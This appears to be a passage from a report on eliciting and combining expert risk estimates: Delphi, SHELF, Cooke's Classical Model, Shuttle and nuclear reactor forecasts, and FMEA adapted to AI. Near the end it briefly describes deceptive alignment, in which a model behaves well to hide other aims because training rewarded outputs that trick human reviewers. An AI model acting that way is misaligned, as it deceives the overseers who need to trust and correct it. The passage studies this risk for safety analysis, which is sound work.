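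Experts may not have to speak to each other to get these benefits. Rowe and Wright cite six studies comparing Delphi, in which experts write, with the nominal group technique, in which they talk. Talking gave better results in two studies, writing in one, and the other three found no notable difference. Written reasons may work nearly as well as a conversation, and they make it easier to hide who is senior.

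There is no comparable test for SHELF's last step, in which the group agrees on the observer's view. O'Hagan says that nobody can yet tell which of the leading protocols is most accurate. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign many real experts to the protocols and repeat this on many questions whose answers later became known, which the field has generally regarded as impractical. An analyst can still learn something from each SHELF meeting by also averaging the private estimates. If the agreed distribution is much narrower than the spread of those estimates, the written record should contain the argument that justified it.

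## Combining estimates and weighting experts by test performance

After a Delphi or IDEA exchange, the experts usually still disagree, so the analyst has to combine their answers with a formula. For example, if five experts put the probability of a failure at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the arithmetic mean is about 5.3%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.4%. A company with a 2% limit would hold the technology back if it used the arithmetic mean, but go ahead if it used the median or the geometric mean of odds.

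### Three kinds of average

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. The median is the middle estimate. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, multiplies the odds of all *n* experts, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \bar{o} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} o_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}$$

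A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25, and 0.1% becomes odds of about 0.001. The combined odds in the example are 0.0146.

The three formulas respond very differently when one expert changes an answer.

| Change to the five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1% | 1.4% |
| The highest rises from 20% to 50% | 11.3% | 1% | 1.9% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 5.3% | 1% | 0.37% |
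| The lowest falls to zero | 5.3% | 1% | 0% |

The mean is the right formula if one of the experts has the correct failure rate and each is equally likely to be that expert. The 1.05% figure for an agent whose design was either sound or flawed was this kind of average. The highest estimate dominates the mean, which is reasonable if the most worried expert may know something the others don't.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all the experts are estimating the same probability from separate evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Such errors tend to cancel when the analyst multiplies the odds. If a test result triples every expert's odds, it also triples the combined odds, so the analyst can update the estimates before or after combining them. However, one overconfident expert can pull the combined estimate close to zero. *A Comparison of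 Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) avoids the general version of this formula partly because a single expert's zero forces the group's answer to zero.

The median is safest when an answer may be a mistake, such as that of the reef participant who entered 60 starfish instead of 0.6. But taking the median would also have meant ignoring the estimate of the security engineer who had read the agent's default settings.

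The choice of formula matters much less for common events. For estimates of 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 75%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds are both about 54%, and the median is 50%. The highest estimate is less than twice the lowest, whereas estimates of a rare failure can easily differ by a factor of 200. If different formulas give results on both sides of the limit, the analyst should report all of them, along with the individual estimates.

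### Averaging ranges

When experts give percentiles for a failure rate, the analyst can average either the percentiles or the full distributions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) illustrates the difference with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but lies outside both. Averaging the distributions gives a range from about 0 to 11, which reflects the disagreement.

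Averaging experts' medians instead of their distributions is a common mistake that can cause large errors. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions.

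Averaging percentiles harms the ranges even more. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaged percentiles failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies, while averaged distributions failed it in only one.

### How the Classical Model scores experts

All these formulas count every expert equally. The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions.

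Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every calibration question and for every quantity the company wants to estimate. The method therefore suits questions about quantities, such as how many of 1,000 companies will have an outage. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but according to *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), it needs many more calibration questions and analysts have rarely used it.

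The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how many of the *N* true answers fall into each bin and compares the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p*:

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}, \qquad C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\right)$$

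*I* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. *C*, the expert's statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst gets this p-value from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

| True answers in each bin | Meaning | Statistical accuracy |
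|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Exactly as stated | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Ranges slightly too narrow | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Ranges slightly too wide | 0.24 |
| 1, 3, 15, 1 | Medians usually too low | 0.03 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 90% ranges contain half the answers | 0.00014 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 90% ranges contain 40% of the answers | 0.0000014 |

In the last row, *I* is 0.751, so 2*N* times *I* is 30.0. The probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 30.0 is about 1.4 in a million. The row above shows results typical of untrained people.

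The score treats overestimates and underestimates alike. An expert with counts of 1, 15, 3 and 1, whose medians are usually too high, would also get 0.03. Underestimating a failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it, so the analyst should look at the counts as well as the score.

An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes a background range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus a margin of usually 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of the background range that falls into each of the expert's bins, the score is

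$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

and the analyst averages it over the questions. On a background of 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Hanea and Nane point out that 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, because that expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. A high score therefore doesn't always mean a narrow 90% range. If the answers span more than about four powers of ten, as they may for rare failures, the analyst should use a logarithmic background.

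The analyst averages the experts' distributions, weighting each expert in proportion to accuracy times informativeness. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get zero weight. Suppose one expert has an accuracy of 1 and an informativeness of 0.5, and another has an accuracy of 0.62 and an informativeness of 1. Their products are 0.5 and 0.62, so they get 45% and 55% of the weight. A third expert with an accuracy of 0.0000014 would get almost no weight, even with an informativeness of 3.

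*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to set the cutoff: a fixed value such as 0.05, a value low enough to include everyone, or the value that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. The last option usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Analysts can also use item weights, which vary by question, so that an expert who gives a wide range on one question has less influence on that question.

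Cooke argues against adding up a score for each question, as the Brier score does. Someone who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether 50 or all 100 come up heads. This objection is weaker when several experts answer the same questions, because anyone who had given heads a higher probability would have scored better if all 100 were heads.

### Nine experts on the Great Lakes

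Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that invasive species arriving by ship have done to the Great Lakes. Nobody could observe what the lakes would be worth without these species, so nine specialists estimated it. They also answered 13 calibration questions about figures that government agencies later published, such as the commercial fish catch in 2006.

The experts' accuracy scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. The least accurate expert was also the most informative, which is dangerous if nobody tests the experts. Only two experts received weight, 65% and 35%. Their combined distribution had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all experts were weighted equally. The median damage estimates were similar under both methods, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights.

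### Performance on the questions that set the weights

In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy above 0.05. Performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when each expert had the same weight on every question, and in 31 with item weights, which vary by question. Cooke later extended the count to 58 studies, and item weights did better than equal weights in 53 of them.

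These are in-sample results, meaning the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them. We would expect the weights to look good on such a test, as a student would if the exam repeated the practice questions.

Weighting also can't make up for a panel in which nobody is well calibrated. In a study of future antibiotic resistance in Spain, accuracy was about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights.

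### Performance on questions held back

A fairer test sets the weights using some of the calibration questions and scores the combined distribution on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten questions, they tried all 45 ways to choose eight and averaged the scores on the two left out each time.

Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. However, the advantage was much smaller than before. In the Great Lakes study, the combined score with performance weights had been more than ten times the score with equal weights, but it was only 2% higher on the held-back questions.

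Cooke and colleagues repeated the test with 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of the studies, and their combined score was typically 1.63 times as high. Their average accuracy was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so the whole advantage came from informativeness. Doubling informativeness roughly halves the width of a 90% range.

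Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5 on such a test, so neither result is bad, and a narrower range is more useful if it is nearly as reliable. But a regulator who mainly fears underestimating a failure rate might prefer the wider range. The combined score uses a particular trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and the regulator may weigh the two differently.

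For single best estimates, the averaging method matters more than the weighting. Averaging experts' medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the medians of performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as those from the medians of equally weighted distributions. Equally weighted distributions therefore gave errors only about 13% larger than performance-weighted ones. An analyst without time to write calibration questions can get most of the improvement by averaging the distributions with equal weights.

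### The case for equal weights

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights would do better than equal weights on new questions. In 2008, he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weights would occur about 21% of the time.

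Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question biases the test against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks better and gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for tails drops to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail.

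This reply is correct about the bias, but it also shows that the weights can depend heavily on a single answer. Real panels have the same problem. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on which questions were used. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, but not the particular weights in any one study.

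A related objection is that the usual ten questions are too few. Williams and colleagues report Clemen's view that the method probably needs more. They also cite Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who calculated in 2015 that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments.

Luck is a serious problem with so few questions. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. The expert still has a 15% chance of looking well calibrated, with at most one of ten answers falling outside the ranges. In a panel of ten such experts, the chance that at least one looks well calibrated is about 80% if their errors are independent. A cutoff chosen to maximise the combined score could then give that expert all the weight. With 20 questions, each expert's chance of at most two misses is only 3.5%.

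Cooke concedes that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that the differences within most panels are large. In the 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. This is a good reason to give the worst experts very little weight, but it doesn't justify fine distinctions among the best. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who scored 0.83 and 0.39 even though their answers to ten questions differed only in four medians. They advise analysts to treat both as well calibrated, and recommend using at least 15 questions where time allows.

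Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are only luck. For each of the 49 studies, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's experts 1,000 times, which removed any lasting difference in skill. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should be above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three studies. It was in 20. They estimate that luck alone could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

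That result is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better on the calibration questions. It can't show that they are also better on the question the company cares about, because almost nobody observes the answer. Of the 45 studies before 2006, only two later had data on the quantities the experts were asked to estimate, and none of the next 33 did.

For an ordinary panel, a reasonable compromise is to give no weight to experts who do extremely badly on the test questions and equal weight to the rest. Colson and Cooke themselves suggest that an analyst might choose equal weights if performance weights do worse on held-back questions. Reporting the results under both equal and performance weights would show whether the choice affects the decision.

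### SHELF against the Classical Model

Williams and colleagues compared the Classical Model and SHELF on one panel of three specialists in motor neurone disease, who were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test. Each specialist answered ten calibration questions alone. The researchers calculated the Classical Model's answer to each question using weights based on the specialists' performance on the other nine. The specialists then met, saw everyone's answers without names, and agreed on a SHELF distribution for each question.

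| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |

SHELF did best on the two scores for the whole distribution, and the Classical Model had the most accurate medians. SHELF had an advantage, however, because the experts were answering the questions for a second time, with facilitators there to explain them. Three experts and ten questions are also too few to show which method is generally better.

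The study is more informative about how discussion and weighting handle the same problem. Four of the ten questions asked for patients per 100,000 people, and the other six asked for percentages. On those four, one expert's answers were far from the other two experts', with a squared error more than 100 times as large as either colleague's. The experts' views moved closer together in the meeting, possibly because the discussion cleared up confusion about the scale. The Classical Model gave the outlying expert no weight, but without those four questions that expert would have had the largest weight of the three, 45%.

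An analyst can use both methods. Discussion before the final private estimates would help correct misunderstandings, and answers to calibration questions would show which experts' ranges still deserve little trust.

### Calibration questions for something without a precedent

Weighting experts by test performance assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the real question. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, and that their scores on those questions don't predict how well they do in their own field, so general-knowledge questions are unsuitable. The best calibration question is a forecast in the same field whose outcome will be known soon after the elicitation. If a technology has never operated, the analyst has to use related cases.

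Hanea and Nane describe a parasite that had appeared in an oyster species it had not infected before, so there were no data on its effects there. The analysts instead asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Engineers could likewise ask how a new component has performed in other machines and how older components have failed in the new machine's surroundings. The same approach could work for an AI agent.

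Calibration questions should also require the same kind of reasoning as the real question. If a failure depends on a fault occurring and a safeguard then missing it, a question about how often faults occur tests only the first part of the judgment. Hanea and Nane recommend asking calibration questions in exactly the same format as the real one, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. The motor neurone study suggests that this matters for rare events, since an expert who did comparatively well with percentages did badly with rates per 100,000. For a failure expected about once in 10,000 uses, at least some calibration questions should have answers that small.

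The test questions must have answers that the experts can't remember or look up. Colson and Cooke suggest drawing questions from forthcoming reports, unpublished data, and unusual subgroups of published data. If the subject spans several fields, the questions need to cover all of them, or a security specialist may be given less weight for knowing little about hardware.

Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. As a check, the analyst can show the calibration questions to people who will use the estimate, before anyone knows the scores, and ask whether they would trust an expert more for answering them well. If they wouldn't, the analyst has no good reason to depart from equal weights.

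## Expert estimates for rockets and reactors compared with the record

Analysts rarely learn whether an elicited failure probability was right. The Space Shuttle and nuclear power plants are exceptions, because experts estimated their chances of failure while both were still fairly new, and both then ran for decades.

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles (Jones, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*). Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, in January 1986, after hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up during reentry in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch.

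### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. He points out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

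If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two accidents are therefore enough to reject the managers' figure, but too few to confirm the engineers' figure precisely. Assuming a constant risk, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

Feynman also collected estimates for the three main engines alone. Neither accident began in the engines, so the engines caused no losses in 135 flights. The last column treats each estimate as the chance that the engines destroy the Shuttle.

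| Who gave the estimate | Estimate per flight | Chance of 135 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

The record here mildly favours the lower estimates. But it favours management's estimate over the Marshall engineers' by a factor of only 1.6, and NASA kept improving the engines, so 30 good years don't show that the higher estimates were wrong in 1986.

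The boosters were solid-fuel rockets, which already had a long record. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design. He believed special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle's boosters, two per flight, failed once in 270 uses, which fits his judgment well.

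NASA officials disregarded the record because it came from uncrewed rockets. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that the agency required its risk analysts to use the opinions of its own experts, who estimated the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. Early studies that relied on such opinions gave a total risk of one in several thousand.

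### Critical items without probabilities

Before Challenger, NASA managed the Shuttle's risks mainly with FMEA. Unlike carmakers, NASA's analysts classified each failure by its worst possible effect and did not multiply ratings. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could destroy the Shuttle, and "1R" if it had a backup. NASA put both kinds of part on a Critical Items List and could fly with them only if managers approved a waiver based on a written justification.

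The National Research Council, which audited NASA's safety review after the Challenger accident, found that these justifications seemed biased towards proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. The rules also treated every item in the two classes alike, regardless of how likely it was to fail. When NASA reviewed its FMEAs after the accident, the list grew from 2,369 items to 4,686. The longer list was more complete, but managers still couldn't use it to tell which items to worry about most.

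NASA had turned away from probabilities during the Apollo programme. Analysts had entered deliberately pessimistic figures for each subsystem, and these combined into alarmingly high estimates of overall risk, which successful flights then contradicted. Paté-Cornell and Dillon argue that these wrong results discredited the whole method. Experts who "play safe" with every component can therefore distort an estimate as much as overconfident ones.

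FMEA could not provide a total either, because its results were qualitative and the risks could not be added up, as Hamlin, Canga and colleagues explain in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. Two pilot studies after the accident found that a small number of items accounted for most of the risk, which the lists had not shown, and that NASA's earlier analyses had missed several important failure modes.

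### Fault trees and shared causes

To calculate a total probability, analysts divide an accident into events that have failure records or that experts can judge. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a fuel leak, and branches on what happens next, such as whether the crew detects the leak and whether the valves isolate it. A fault tree works backwards from each failed branch to its causes. The analyst adds the probabilities of the causes if any one is enough, which is accurate when they are small, and multiplies the probabilities if several things must fail together.

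Boyer's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2018) lists expert opinion and databases of component failures among NASA's sources for failure probabilities. Experts often supply conditional probabilities, usually between 0.1 and 0.9, such as the chance that a landing Shuttle crashes if a tyre has burst.

Multiplying is safe only if the failures are independent. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, both fail once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a design error or a maintenance mistake repeated on each. With *p* as the failure probability and *β* as the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is

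$$P = \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2$$

The first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million, so the total is about 51 times the independent figure. It would be 11 times as high if the shared fraction were 1%, and 101 times if it were 10%. An analyst who asks experts only how often each safeguard fails will not learn the shared fraction, which matters most to the total.

Adding more safeguards of the same kind helps less than it seems to. Boyer gives an example with three valves in which 4.7% of a valve's failures come from a cause shared by all three. Multiplying the valves' failure rates gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but the shared cause alone contributes 47 in a million. A more detailed model lowers this to 26 in a million, which is still 26,000 times the result of multiplying the rates.

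The joint that failed on Challenger had a backup O-ring. Cold impairs these seals, and the launch day was unusually cold. The backup was made of the same rubber and was exposed to the same cold.

### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

Hamlin and colleagues describe the model that NASA eventually built from such trees, with contributions from almost 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others. In 2009, it gave a risk of 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90% range of 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. They consider this close to the record at the time, which was two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The agreement is a weak test of the model because the modellers already knew about both accidents. They were also estimating the risk of the Shuttle after NASA's repairs, while the losses happened to earlier versions.

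Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the model to work backwards through the programme, undoing the repairs one by one. The calculated risk was 1 in 12 on the first flight, still about 1 in 10 just before Challenger, and 1 in 90 at the end. It barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and it then fell in steps, mostly after accidents. It also rose once, by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the Shuttle.

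These early figures may be too high because of hindsight. At a risk of 1 in 10 to 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident without a loss was only 8% to 12%.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, recalculated the shuttle's risk as if neither accident had happened. They concluded that a detailed analysis just before Challenger would have underestimated the risk by a factor of five. Comparing their result with Feynman's range gives a rough breakdown of the managers' error by source.

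| Estimate for the Shuttle in early 1986 | Risk per flight | Times lower than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Model with knowledge of both accidents | about 1 in 10 | |
| Same model without that knowledge | about 1 in 50 | 5 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

The fivefold error came from scenarios that a careful analyst would have left out or underrated. The engineers' judgment added little to it. By far the largest difference is between the engineers' estimates and those of their managers.

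There had been some warning of the scenarios behind the fivefold error. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a ring in a test had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so they had no safety margin, just as a new bridge has none if its beams crack under the normal load.

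Two years before the Columbia accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon wrote that debris from the tank's foam insulation was part of the risk to the heat-shield tiles. They added that separate NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. The foam that destroyed Columbia hit a different part of the heat shield, but experts knew much of the scenario and had underestimated it.

It is harder to say how much of the thousandfold gap was due to pressure. NASA had promised frequent, cheap flights, and a high risk estimate would have threatened the programme. Feynman wrote that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether to outsiders or to itself. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that the managers followed their rules and sincerely believed the seals were an acceptable risk, because each safe return had made the damage seem more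 normal.

If Vaughan is right, asking the managers in private would not have made their estimates much better. Asking the engineers separately would still have helped, because it would have put a disagreement by a factor of 1,000 within NASA on record before the launch. NASA instead gave its analysts one official figure, which hid the disagreement.

### Estimating a meltdown before one had happened

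The first estimates for nuclear reactors came from opinion alone. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the chance of an accident in which the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment building all failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the answer was around 1 in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that nobody knew, or would ever know, the exact figure.

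The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used fault trees and event trees instead of a poll. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years and about 70 person-years of effort. His team had to estimate the risk because none of the roughly 50 American plants then running had had a serious release of radioactivity. The study's summary, which the Canadian campaign group CCNR reproduces in *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, reported some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record showed only that the core-melt rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, with 95% confidence.

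The team traced how a burst pipe or another disturbance could lead to melting fuel if safety systems then failed. It entered failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, using judgment where records were thin, and treated failures with a shared cause separately. The study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and it put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five in either direction.

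A successor, NUREG-1150, examined five American plants around 1990. Its analysts combined plant records with newer fault trees, and asked panels of specialists for probability distributions on questions that could not be settled with data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the report that interprets the results, gives each plant's core-damage frequency as a 90% range, with the top between 10 and 100 times the bottom.

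Two of the five plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, had also been in the 1975 study, and their median estimates were now lower. The lower medians were the net result of large increases and decreases. At Surry, analysts had since recognised that the seals on the cooling pumps could fail, which helped to raise the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. But the plant had also connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could back up the other, and this more than offset the added risk from leaks.

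NUREG-1150 warns readers to be cautious about any frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because accidents the analysts had not considered could outweigh those they had. The Grand Gulf plant had a median of around 1 in a million, but the top of its range was above 1 in 100,000. Operating experience can't confirm such low numbers for individual plants. Five reactors running for 30 years each would have a 98.5% chance of avoiding a core melt even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

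### Counting core melts

Benjamin and colleagues compare the 1975 estimate with the record of commercial reactors worldwide. They count three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, in about 15,000 reactor-years. The observed rate is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimate. The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate.

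The observed rate depends on what one counts. The 1975 study covered only American water-cooled designs, and Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different. Leaving out Chernobyl but keeping the same number of reactor-years gives a rate of 1 in 7,500. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents, with Chernobyl included, gives five melts, or 1 in 3,000. But the three Fukushima melts were not independent, because one tsunami caused them all.

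Three accidents are too few to prove the estimate wrong. If the true rate were the study's 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%. The 95% interval for the rate, about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, just includes the study's figure. The observed rate is also within the study's stated uncertainty of a factor of five.

The causes of the accidents provide better evidence than the count. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments left operators unable to tell what was happening in the reactor, a problem the 1975 study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions that existing analyses did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known type of risk, so the rate from known causes is 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. This suggests that the team judged the listed failures fairly well and erred mainly by leaving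 others out. However, a single accident is weak support for that reading. Removing the failures a forecast missed is also an easy way to excuse it, and people living near a plant are exposed to those failures too.

The 1957 poll did much worse. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in a million per reactor-year, the chance of two in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 9,000. The comparison is not exact, because the poll concerned American plants. Still, the poll's poor result fits a lesson Paté-Cornell and Dillon draw from the boosters, that experts are unlikely to be accurate if they guess the failure probability of a whole complex system when they could analyse its parts instead.

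### Failure rates for parts and young designs

Even the failure rates for individual components are often expert judgments. IEEE Standard 500, a handbook of these rates for nuclear plants, used a Delphi survey to gather them, so an analyst who looks up a rate there is using elicited opinion, although it appears in a table like a measurement.

Failure rates counted elsewhere can also mislead. Peach Bottom's maintenance programme cut the failure rates of its emergency diesel generators by a factor of ten, so an industry-wide figure would have been badly wrong for that plant. When NASA's modellers rechecked their data, they could not substantiate the probabilities behind one scenario, a cracked turbine wheel in a power unit. Deliberately cautious replacement values put the scenario among the Shuttle's ten greatest dangers. However, Boyer reports that calculated rates of crew error compared well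 with simulator records in three cases.

Failure rates also depend on a system's age. Benjamin and colleagues cite data on mechanical devices that failed up to 12 times as often when new as when mature, and on Army equipment that failed up to six times as often. They attribute a factor of two to better technology and the rest to problems nobody had recognised at first. For several systems, they compare the total initial risk with the part that came from known causes.

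| System | Early total risk divided by risk from known causes |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in extreme haste | about 10 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Mechanical devices | about 6 |
| Shuttle before Challenger | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Army equipment | about 3 |
| Delta rocket, developed from the older Thor | about 1 |

These ratios suggest multiplying a calculated risk by a factor that depends on how new and how rushed the design is. Delta needed almost no correction because its engineers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches. The ratios depend on judgments about which failures count as known. Also, every system in the table was made of parts that engineers had designed and could test separately. Touzet and colleagues propose adapting fault trees to AI, but *From nuclear safety to LLM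 security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) considers a full probabilistic analysis impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can list all the ways they might fail.

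## Using FMEA on AI systems

FMEA is less demanding than a fault tree, because a team can fix the failures it lists without calculating the system's total risk. Engineers adapting it to AI have added to the causes a team should consider. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version called AI-FMEA, which links each failure to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would prevent or limit it. The causes can include the data, the model, its tools, attackers or the organisation that uses it. For example, an outside service may change the format of its replies, and the resulting errors may go unnoticed because nobody knows whom to alert.

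Touzet and colleagues fill in a line for a far larger failure, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide other aims. The component is the training meant to align the model with human wishes, and the cause is that this training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. They rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. The danger is clear from this line, but the occurrence rating could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in a million.

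### Sorting an agent's errors by severity

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) applies FMEA to an agent that was already running. The method selects which warnings from monitoring software a person should see.

The method uses records of each run, which include scores for whether the output was correct, whether the agent followed its instructions and whether the work was worth its cost. The records also include broken rules, software errors and human interventions. The method groups failures by type and assesses each for severity, probability (the chance that it will happen or recur) and exposure (how much of the system it affects and for how long). Exposure replaces FMEA's detection rating. The severity levels come from an American military safety standard, and each has its own response.

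| Severity | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Halt automated processing and alert a person at once |
| Critical | Results are materially wrong, or significant findings are missing | A person reviews the output before anyone relies on it |
| Marginal | Results are worse but usable | People check a sample from time to time |
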